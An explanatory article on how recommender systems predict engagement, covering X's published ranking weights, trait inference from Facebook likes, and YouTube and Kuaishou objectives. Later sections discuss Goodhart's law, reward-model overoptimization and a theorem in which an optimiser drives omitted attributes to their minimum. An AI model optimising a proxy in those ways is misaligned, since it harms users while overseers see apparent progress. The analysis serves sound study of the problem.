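# Machine learning that predicts engagement and targets content, and what its objective leaves out

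## What do platforms predict about people, and from what records?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts from friends, videos by strangers, products or adverts. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all use recommender systems because each platform holds far more material than anyone could look through. These systems rely on machine learning, in which a program learns rules from examples instead of being given them by a programmer. The examples are records of what people did when they were shown earlier items.

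### What a platform records

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists signals Instagram uses to make predictions. They include skimming past a photograph, stopping at one, swiping through a set of pictures, turning on a video's sound and sending the video to a friend. Instagram also records whether a person looks at the first post for at least three seconds, whether they visit the author's profile and how long they stay there, and how often they have tapped the reshare button in the past 28 days. Someone who never likes or comments on anything still supplies much of this data by pausing on some posts and skipping others.

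Other services keep similar logs. TikTok's introduction to its recommender system lists the videos a person has watched, finished, liked or skipped, the accounts they follow, their region and their phone's language setting. Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system* lists, among other signals, links that took the person off Facebook, time spent viewing comments on photos, and how closely the person's activity has matched earlier predictions of it. Meta says it uses thousands of signals across Facebook and Instagram. Shops use purchase histories for the same purpose.

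Engagement means recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Platforms also record signs of dislike. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes predicting how likely a person is to hide a short video or ask to see fewer like it. PPC Land counted 15 predicted actions in the source code that X released in 2026, including blocking, muting and reporting.

### How a model learns from the records

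Each time the system shows someone an item, it logs the person, the item, the circumstances, and what followed. Training fits a model to a very large number of these records so that it can estimate what will follow when a person sees an item they have not seen before.

Take a model that predicts whether someone will share a video. For every past showing it receives a list of numbers: how many of this author's videos the person has finished, how long the video is, how often other people have shared it. The simplest suitable model, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z. It then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1:

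p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights start out arbitrary, so the first predictions are poor. For each prediction p, the training program computes an error, which is −ln(p) if the person shared the video and −ln(1 − p) if not. If the person did share it, a prediction of 10% gives an error of 2.30 and a prediction of 60% gives 0.51. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, and repeats the process many times. Large platforms use neural networks with up to billions of weights instead of one weighted sum, but they train them the same way.

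This procedure works without identifying the causes of the patterns it uses. If people who scroll after midnight share more videos of dogs, the weights will reflect that, whether the cause is tiredness, loneliness or the habits of dog owners. This is useful for prediction as long as the association lasts. It also means that a model can accurately predict what Ana will do without showing its engineers why she does it.

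Collaborative filtering, one of the oldest methods in the field, is the clearest example of this because it can work without any description of the items. In the invented table below, 1 means the person watched a video to the end and 0 means they skipped it. Ana has not yet seen the football video.

| Person | Baking bread | Mending a bicycle | Chess opening | Football highlights | Agreement with Ana |
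|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | ? | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Ema | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

Half of the other four people finished the football video, so a prediction that ignored Ana's history would be 0.5. Collaborative filtering gives more weight to people who have behaved as she has. With the agreement shares as weights, the estimate is (1 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1/3 × 0) divided by the sum of the weights, 2, or about 0.83. The system would show Ana the football video, even though the table has no information about football or how it relates to bread. TikTok gives a similar example. If another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video that user has interacted with.

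Real tables have millions of rows and are almost entirely empty, so engineers compress them. A common technique replaces each person and each item with a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a person's list by an item's list approximately reproduces the known entries. The same multiplication then predicts the missing entries. A new video has no past reactions to compress, which is one reason most systems also use descriptions of the content itself.

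### What the records reveal about a person

A table of people and items can also yield predictions about the people. The best-known demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had taken psychological tests through a Facebook application called myPersonality. The researchers recorded which of 55,814 pages and statements each volunteer had "liked", compressed the table to 100 numbers per person (30 for a few traits with little data), and fitted regression models to predict traits from those numbers. They tested each model on people whose data had not been used to fit it.

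The models correctly distinguished African American from white users in 95% of cases, men from women in 93%, Democrats from Republicans in 85%, and gay from heterosexual men in 88%. They were least accurate, at 60%, when predicting whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21.

Each of these percentages is an AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It measures how often the model can tell which is which when given one person from each group. Picking out members of a small group from a crowd is much harder. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. A model with an AUC of about 0.88 could, at some cut-off, find 80% of the gay men while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. Among 1,000 men, it would then flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and about 191 heterosexual men, so about 15% of the flags would be correct.

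For traits measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. The openness figure was close to 0.50, the correlation between scores when the same people take the questionnaire twice. It is still modest in absolute terms. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later discussion of the study, notes that a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 16% of shared variance.

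The predictions rested largely on associations that few people would guess. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on likes that were less informative but more popular, such as Britney Spears. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of a high intelligence score, and Kosinski and colleagues could offer no obvious reason for it. People who want to keep a trait private therefore have little idea which likes to withhold.

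The sample consisted of volunteers who had chosen to take personality tests online, and their average age was under 26. Some results came from small subgroups, with 1,350 people for intelligence and 766 for parental separation. The researchers assigned ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures. Re-analysis has become harder because the administrators took the myPersonality database down in 2018, according to *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling*.

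Later work broadly supports the finding on personality, including its modest size. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. One found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five standard personality traits, and the other found an average of about 0.3. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used likes and status updates to predict income, with a correlation of 0.43 in a sample of 2,623 Americans.

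A single interest predicts much less about a person than the whole record does. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, compared ten years of likes from 601 Facebook users in Italy with their scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire. No topic of interest had an average correlation with any trait stronger than 0.15, and the researchers found no notable correlations for agreeableness or emotional stability. This suggests that a single like reveals little about someone's personality, which is consistent with the 2013 result because that came from combining many weak clues.

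A company can predict whether Ana will finish the next video without estimating her age or politics. Its predictions still reflect such traits, because people who differ in age or politics also differ in what they click. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) looked for this association in Facebook's advertising. They gave a language model only the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers and asked it to guess each person's traits. It got gender right for 76% of them and party preference for 42%, compared with 50% and 20% for random guesses weighted by national statistics. On income it did hardly better than the random guesses, at 9% against 8%. The paper describes the reconstruction as accurate, which is generous for party preference, where the model was wrong more often than right. Still, the adverts alone gave some indication of the volunteers'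 gender and politics.

### From film ratings to attention

Recommender systems were first built to help people choose. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked people questions about themselves, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. In the early 1990s research groups replaced the stereotypes with ratings, and recommended articles to each reader based on the ratings of others who had scored the same articles similarly. Netflix, then a DVD-by-post rental company, gave the method its most famous test in 2006, when it offered a million dollars to anyone who could make its predictions of film ratings 10% more accurate. These rating systems predicted judgements that people gave deliberately.

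Few people leave ratings, but every visit to a website produces clicks, so search engines, advertising firms and news sites trained models to predict clicks. Video services turned to predicting viewing time. The Wall Street Journal tested TikTok's feed and found that viewing time mattered more than anything else the app analysed, according to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm*. Feeds now predict many actions at once, and some of these predictions are not about a person's reaction to the item itself. For example, Meta lists among Instagram's predictions how likely the first post is to keep someone spending time in the feed for the rest of the session.

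The purpose of prediction changed along with its target. A retailer that studies which goods sell together, or a psychologist who relates likes to personality, describes past behaviour. A feed uses its predictions to choose what a person sees next, so it influences the behaviour it will record. If a feed predicts that Ana will engage strongly with football, it shows her football, and tomorrow's log will contain her response to football but not to the chess lesson she never saw.

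### Why companies maximise engagement

A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximize. For a feed, this is usually a combination of predicted actions, which the system turns into a score for each item.

The objective uses engagement as a measurable proxy for what the designer or the user cares about. Meta says that one of Instagram's predictions is "how likely you are to enjoy this post". The signals listed under it are whether the person likes, comments on or reshares the post, how long they spend on it, and the type of media, which determines the expected viewing time. The platform has no direct record of enjoyment. If Ana spends ten seconds on a picture because it delights her and ten on another because it frightens her, the platform records the same viewing time for both.

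Platforms also impose constraints, which are limits that a system must respect while it maximises its objective. TikTok does not recommend videos from accounts whose holders are under 16, however many people might watch them. Meta removes posts that its models predict to be objectionable under its rules, or ranks them lower. These feeds therefore do not maximise engagement alone. But such constraints apply only to material that a rule covers and the platform detects, and the objective determines the order of everything else.

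Platforms predict engagement largely because of how they earn their money. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it from advertising, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That is roughly $18 for the quarter for each of the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day. Advertising income depends on how many adverts the company shows and what it charges for each. Meta showed 10% more adverts than a year earlier at an average price 14% higher, and together these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in revenue. The longer people scroll, the more adverts Meta can show them. More scrolling also helps raise prices, because it gives Meta a longer record from which to predict who will buy, and advertisers pay for better predictions. Common Sense Media (2024) also describes TikTok as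 relying on engagement for advertising revenue.

In October 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that better recommendations were lifting engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta posts $51.24 bn revenue in Q3*. A year later the finance chief, Susan Li, credited AI with substantial extra advertising revenue, which she attributed partly to more user interaction and better recommendations, ABC Color reported. Both were addressing shareholders who want to hear that heavy spending on AI pays off, and neither separated the effect of recommendations from everything else that changed in the year. Their explanations do show that Meta's management watches engagement.

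Engagement is also easy to measure. Software records it automatically for every user within seconds, and in the same units for a recipe in Portuguese and a political speech in Hindi. An engineer who changes the model can show the new version to a random group of users and compare their viewing time with everyone else's within days. Truth and wellbeing are harder to measure, because someone has to check whether a post was true and ask users whether a month of scrolling left them better or worse off, and they may not reply.

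Engagement is only a proxy, even for revenue. The company's income next year depends on whether people keep coming back, and a log of tonight's actions measures that poorly. An hour of irritated scrolling raises tonight's viewing time even if the user deletes the app next week.

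## How does a predicted action decide what someone sees?

A prediction that Ana has a 5% chance of replying to a post has no effect until software uses it to decide where the post goes in her feed. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that does this for its For You feed, the timeline that opens by default. It released a first version on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish the code and to do so again every four weeks, as PPC Land reported. Major updates followed on 15 May and 13 August. The first releases showed how the system fits together but left out the numbers that set how much each predicted action counts, which X added in August.

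### Gathering candidates

When Ana opens the app, the software collects her recent likes, replies and shares, the accounts and topics she follows, and a record of the posts it has already shown her. It then makes a shortlist of posts, because running its most accurate model on every post on the platform would take too long.

X (2026), in the documentation that accompanies the code, describes two main sources of candidates. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts Ana follows. Phoenix searches posts from everyone else, using two encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers of fixed length, which engineers call an embedding. One encoder produces a list for Ana from her profile and past engagement, and the other produces a list for each post. The system compares two lists, u and v, by their dot product:

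u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

Suppose Ana's list is (0.9, 0.2, −0.4). A post about cycling with the list (0.8, 0.1, −0.5) scores 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A post about chess with the list (0.1, 0.9, 0.6) scores 0.09 + 0.18 − 0.24 = 0.03. The system keeps the posts with the highest scores, so the cycling post makes the shortlist and the chess post probably does not. Real lists are much longer. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers. A post's list is the same for every user, so the platform can compute it in advance and needs a fresh list only for Ana.

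*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an account of the August code by a blogger who traced it with the help of AI, finds that Ana's list depends on both a lasting representation of her and her latest actions. If she starts replying to chess posts, more of them should reach the shortlist. Until then, a chess post that Phoenix leaves off the shortlist gets no ranking score, even if she would have loved it.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, Ana's own posts, posts she has already seen and posts that require a subscription she doesn't have. They also remove posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. None of these filters checks whether a post's claims are true.

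### Predicting each action

For each remaining post, a larger model estimates what Ana would do if she saw it. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. A language model takes in a sequence of words and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The ranking model instead takes in Ana's engagement history and a candidate post, and outputs a probability for each action she might take. The May documentation lists 15 actions. By August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model made about sixty predictions, including how many seconds she would spend looking at the post.

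X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. A feature is an input that engineers devise and expect to be informative, such as how often Ana has replied to this author before. Twitter's earlier system had hundreds, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. In the new system, the transformer learns useful patterns from the record of engagement, so it can come to favour a particular kind of post without anyone programming it to. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that X comes to favour angry political content in this way, because the model has learned to associate anger with people staying on the platform. This is plausible, but the code alone cannot establish it, because it does not contain the behaviour from which the model learned.

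For each action, training usually minimises the same error as in the earlier video-sharing model. Its name is cross-entropy, and one formula covers both outcomes, with y = 1 if the person replied, y = 0 if they did not, and p the predicted probability of a reply:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A model that predicts several actions adds up one such loss for each. Suppose people reply to 5 of every 100 posts of some kind. A model that always predicts 0.05 for these posts has an average loss of 0.199. Predicting 0.10 raises the loss to 0.215, and predicting 0.01 raises it to 0.240. In general, if a fraction q of people reply and the model always predicts p, the average loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true frequency of each action, not just the right order of posts. The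 next step depends on these frequencies because it multiplies the probabilities by fixed numbers, so a model that doubled every reply probability would double the weight of replies relative to likes.

The label y records only whether the person acted. A post's accuracy can affect training if it changes how people respond, but the model receives no label for accuracy itself.

X also limits the information its transformer can use to score a post. Transformers use attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of one item draw on information from others. X's model can process a candidate post using Ana's history but not the other candidates, so the post's probabilities don't depend on which posts accompany it. This lets X reuse them. After a fresh request, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and if Ana refreshes within that time, she may get a feed drawn from the same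 pool. However, the transformer gives a post the same probabilities whether it would be the first angry one in her feed or the tenth. Only rules that X applies later can take the feed as a whole into account.

According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, X has not released the trained parameters of the model it runs. Outsiders can run the demonstration model, but they cannot compute what the live system would predict for a given person and post. This is a substantial gap. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's commentary on the 2023 release, argues that data matter much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

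### The weighted sum

The system now has to turn many probabilities into one ranking score. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Engineers choose these weights, which are separate from the weights the neural network learns in training. Two posts with the same predicted probabilities get the same score. If X changes a weight, the order of Ana's feed can change even if her behaviour doesn't.

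Twitter first published such weights in 2023. Social Media Today (2023) reported that Twitter said it would not release training data or model weights. The main code contained only placeholder zeros for the action weights. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the scoring, takes the real values from Twitter's separate machine-learning repository.

Secondary accounts give different weights for replies. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, relayed an interpretation in which a reply was worth 27 reposts. PostEverywhere, which sells social-media software, lists 13.5 for a reply and 1 for a repost, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* also lists 13.5 for a reply. Social Media Today reproduced a third set of numbers from a user's post in April 2023, with a like at 30 and a reply at 1.

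*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces the full list for August 2026. Foreground Digital is a marketing agency, so it is a weak source, but its main values agree with those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The 2023 column below combines figures from PostEverywhere and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
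|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| Following the author | not listed | 4 |
| Negative feedback in general | −74 | not listed |
| Choosing "not interested" | not listed | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | not listed | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | not listed | −31.2 |
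| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), whose title calls copying a link 40 times as valuable as a like, gives the correct ratio of the two weights but is easy to misread as a comparison of counts. According to a comment in the code, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. If Ana has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.05 to the score and the copied link contributes 0.02.

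### Two posts compared

Suppose Ana could see either of two posts. Post A announces that the council will repair a cycle path, and Post B announces that it plans to ban bicycles from the park. The probabilities here are invented, and the weights are from 2023.

| | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
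| Reply (13.5) | 0.01 | 0.1350 | 0.05 | 0.6750 |
| Report (−369) | 0.0001 | −0.0369 | 0.0005 | −0.1845 |
| Ranking score | | 0.148 | | 0.511 |

Ana is more than twice as likely to like post A, and five times as likely to report post B. Post B still ranks far higher, because she is also five times as likely to reply to it and replies carry a large weight. With the disputed weight of 27 for a reply, the scores become 0.283 for post A and 1.186 for post B. With the newest weights, from August 2026, they are 0.077 and 0.153, so post B still ranks higher but by a smaller margin.

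Now suppose that somebody made up the council's plan. If the probabilities stay the same, so does the score, because the formula has no term for whether the post is true. In practice a false post may provoke different behaviour, some of which can raise its score. If Ana replies with a link to the council's minutes to show that the claim is wrong, the system logs a reply, just as it would if she had thanked the author for the warning.

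### Adjustments after the sum

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, in order, several further rules that X applies to the score. If the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero. The post then ranks below every post with a positive total but keeps its place relative to other posts with negative totals.

To help newcomers get seen, another rule lets the system lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. This also helps the model, because a post that nobody sees produces no data to learn from.

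The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. If k is the number of that author's posts already ranked higher, the multiplier is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

so the first post keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and none falls below 25%. Posts from accounts that Ana does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts she does follow. A final step reshuffles roughly the top 150 posts to avoid showing her too many similar ones, by balancing each post's score against its resemblance to the others.

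Such adjustments can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose post A comes from someone Ana follows and post B comes from a stranger. Under the August weights, B's score falls from 0.153 to 0.115, which is still higher than A's 0.077. But X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. If the author of A also follows Ana, A's score rises to 0.227 and A ranks above B. The posts and Ana's likely reactions are the same as before, but the order changes because someone at X decided that conversations between mutual followers deserve more weight, much as Facebook decided in 2018 to put more weight on comments. The bonus applies only to the predicted reply, so it adds almost nothing to the score of a friend's post that Ana would read without replying.

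The system then selects 50 posts, runs a final set of checks and shows Ana 35. It selects extra posts because some may fail the checks. X may then reorder the ordinary posts again so that adverts appear only beside material it considers safe for brands.

### What restrains the score

Some predicted reactions lower a post's score on X, because the weights on reports, blocks and mutes are large and negative. In the example with the 2023 weights, if Ana's predicted chance of reporting post B rises from 5 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000, B's score falls to 0.142, just below A's 0.148. A post that makes people angry enough to report it can therefore rank lower than a dull one.

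The formula uses the estimated chance that this viewer will report a post, and subtracts nothing for reports other people have already made. Many users were therefore mistaken in August when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Coordinated reports might still have an effect through moderation or later training, which the published formula does not cover.

The predicted chance of a report depends on the viewer, so it is a poor guide to whether a post is false. Suppose that post B is false, and that Ana and Ben are equally likely to like it and to reply. Ana does not know that it is false, so her chance of reporting it is only 0.0001. Ben has read the council's minutes, so his chance is 0.002. With the 2023 weights, the post scores 0.658 for Ana and −0.043 for Ben, so the system would put it high in Ana's feed and near the bottom of Ben's, even though only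 Ben would recognise it as false. People also report posts for reasons unrelated to accuracy, including spam, abuse and dislike of the author's opinions. An accurate post that enrages a viewer can therefore have a higher predicted chance of a report than a false one that confirms their beliefs.

Removing a post restricts it more than giving it a low score. X describes a final filter for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, and a separate set of classifiers, which are models that estimate whether a post has a given property, for spam, subject category and breaches of policy. The system can allow a post, cover it with a warning that the viewer can tap through, or drop it. In the August code, posts from strangers face 26 checks that posts from followed accounts do not. Some of the spam classifiers are set to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also catch innocent posts. X accepts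 those errors when it recommends posts from strangers, but not when it shows Ana posts from accounts she follows. One rule, written for Brazil's electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations during the 2026 elections.

The published descriptions of these checks do not include a general test of accuracy, but they are incomplete. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers cannot study them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *What's missing* adds that the release omits the instructions given to the Grok classifiers and some of the rule files, and that X has blanked out several severity thresholds. X did let outside specialists review the code before releasing it, and it is testing a tool that shows some users the labels on their own posts. Social Media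 Today is sceptical of the company's record on openness because the 2023 release was also partial and X did not keep it up to date, despite Musk's promise to do so.

### Watch time, surveys and generated recommendations

YouTube has published less code than X but more about why it chose its objective. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes the same two stages: a search for candidates that uses little compute, then a ranking that uses more. The ranking model predicts how long a person will watch. The engineers had found that ranking by the probability of a click tended to promote videos with deceptive titles or pictures, which people opened and soon abandoned.

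A model that normally predicts clicks can be trained to estimate viewing time by changing how much each training example counts. Each showing that led to a click gets a weight equal to the seconds watched, and every other showing gets a weight of one. The model then learns the ratio of total seconds watched to showings without a click, which is close to the average viewing time per showing as long as clicks are rare. For example, if a video gets 20 clicks in 1,000 showings and people watch for an average of 200 seconds per click, the ratio is 4,000 / 980, or about 4.1 seconds. A video with a misleading title might get 60 clicks in 1,000 showings but average only 20 seconds per click, for a ratio of 1,200 / 940, or about 1.3 seconds. Ranking by viewing time therefore puts the first video ahead, even though the second gets three times as many clicks.

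Viewing time is an imperfect measure because people can watch something to the end and regret it. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at the company, explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that YouTube counts viewing time as valuable only where the rating is four or five stars. Most people never answer a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict what they would have answered. The ratings bring viewers' deliberate judgement back into the objective, as Netflix's film ratings once did. But they still measure what viewers think of a video, and a viewer who does not know that a video is false may give it five stars. YouTube uses separate classifiers and human evaluators to deal with misleading material.

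Some platforms are now replacing the two-stage design. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describes one such system in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). X scores a list of candidates, but OneRec generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each video's content is represented by a short sequence of codes. The model uses a person's viewing history to generate the codes of the next videos to show, one code at a time. Such systems are called generative recommenders, although they select existing videos rather than create new ones.

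Kuaishou's new system uses predicted actions to train the model that recommends videos. Kuaishou first trains the model to reproduce past viewing, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates recommendations, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce those with higher rewards. A second model supplies much of the reward by combining predictions of how the person will respond, such as whether they will like the video or watch it for long. Kuaishou reported that the new system increased time spent by 0.54% in its main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. Its engineers also added a reward term to reduce the number of videos from content farms, which mass-produce clips to attract views, because the predicted responses had not been enough to keep those videos down.

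## Why does an objective without accuracy or harm terms have side effects?

Kuaishou's engineers had to add a term against content farms because predicted likes and viewing time did not keep those videos low in the ranking. The same problem arises with any property an objective omits, because no amount of that property can outweigh even a tiny gain in something the objective counts. In the bicycle ban example, the false post kept its score because Ana's predicted responses stayed the same and the formula had no term for accuracy.

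When an objective has no terms for accuracy or harm, its effect on them depends on which posts attract engagement. Selecting for engagement makes a feed more false or harmful if those posts are, on average, more false or harmful than the rest, and it has the opposite effect if they are less so.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that engineers could give every candidate post one number for engagement, E, and another for harmfulness, H. They measure both in standard deviations from the average post. A standard deviation is a unit of spread, and in a normal distribution (the bell curve) about 2.3% of items lie more than two of them above the average. If E and H are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

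H = ρE + √(1 − ρ²) × ε

where ε is the part of harmfulness that has nothing to do with engagement. Choosing posts by engagement leaves the average of ε at zero, so the average harmfulness of the chosen posts is ρ times their average engagement. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.2, the top 1% of posts by engagement therefore average 0.2 × 2.67 = 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in harmfulness.

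A correlation of 0.2 between engagement and harmfulness is weak, since engagement then accounts for only 4% of the variation in harmfulness, but it still has a noticeable effect at the extremes. Suppose a post counts as seriously harmful when its harmfulness is more than two standard deviations above average. Such posts make up 2.3% of the pool but about 7% of the top 1% by engagement. Their share of the top 1% would be 2.3% with no correlation and about 0.5% with a correlation of −0.2.

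Real systems rank by predicted engagement, so the average harmfulness of the selected posts also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If prediction errors are unrelated to harm, that average is the figure above multiplied by the correlation between predicted and actual engagement. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.2.

| Share of posts selected | Average of the ranking measure | Harmfulness with perfect prediction | Harmfulness when predictions correlate 0.5 with engagement |
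|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

Better prediction usually strengthens the side effect, and so does a larger pool of posts to choose from. But better prediction can weaken it when the model's errors are related to harm. For example, if a crude model overrates posts written in capital letters, and those posts are more often false, a better model could show fewer false posts.

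The correlation also depends on what the engineers count as engagement. Copied links and angry replies may correlate quite differently with accuracy, so changing their weights can change the size of the side effect, or even its direction. A company has to measure the correlation for its own formula, and probably separately for topics such as politics and cooking.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can occur in a feed.

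*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidates are, on average, less exceptional in skill than in height. Similarly, long viewing times come partly from enjoyment and partly from other things that keep people watching. If enjoyment and these other factors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a video four units above average in viewing time will be, on average, two units above average in enjoyment. Selecting videos by viewing time still raises enjoyment, but by less than it raises viewing time.

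The outcome can be much worse when the other reasons vary more wildly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normal, the paper finds only a weak version of the law. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the items with the top measurements. Enormous errors are still rare in this case, but far more common than under a bell curve. For example, if enjoyment adds at most ten minutes to anyone's viewing, but a few videos hold people for an hour by promising an ending that never comes, those few will fill the top of the list. The arithmetic above assumes a normal distribution, which rules out such cases, so it can understate what happens at the very top of a feed.

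In the extremal form, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Someone who watches for forty minutes instead of twenty may well be enjoying the evening more, but someone still watching at four in the morning may be unable to sleep. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

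Causal failures occur when two things go together but one does not cause the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines language models trained against an imperfect automatic judge, gives answer length as an example. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, close friends comment on each other's posts, but a feed that provokes more comments will not necessarily make people closer.

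*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that in the adversarial form, people exploit the measure. Content farms exploit viewing time in this way. Unlike the other three forms, this one requires someone to notice what the system rewards, and it usually gets worse as more people notice.

### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an incomplete objective does more harm than good. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so not every combination is possible. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective for as long as it can.

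By their first theorem, if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the gains might exceed the losses. The second theorem gives two conditions that together rule this out. The first is that, for any level of overall value, the possible states of the world that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad, which is typically true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the machine eventually pushes overall value below any given level.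 The first condition is also necessary. Where it fails, the machine can pursue some incomplete objective without this collapse.

The paper applies the model to a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and wellbeing is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality into the objective. With an invented starting point, the stages might look like this.

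| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | What the objective counts | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation increases overall value at first, because the feed starts with far too little revenue and quality. After the midpoint it reduces overall value, but an engineer who watched only the objective would still see steady progress. The final gain of 0.14 in the objective comes with a loss of 1.86 in overall value. The loss in this example is limited because the constraint uses squares, so pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. The theorem's unlimited losses require a constraint under which cutting an attribute further always frees resources.

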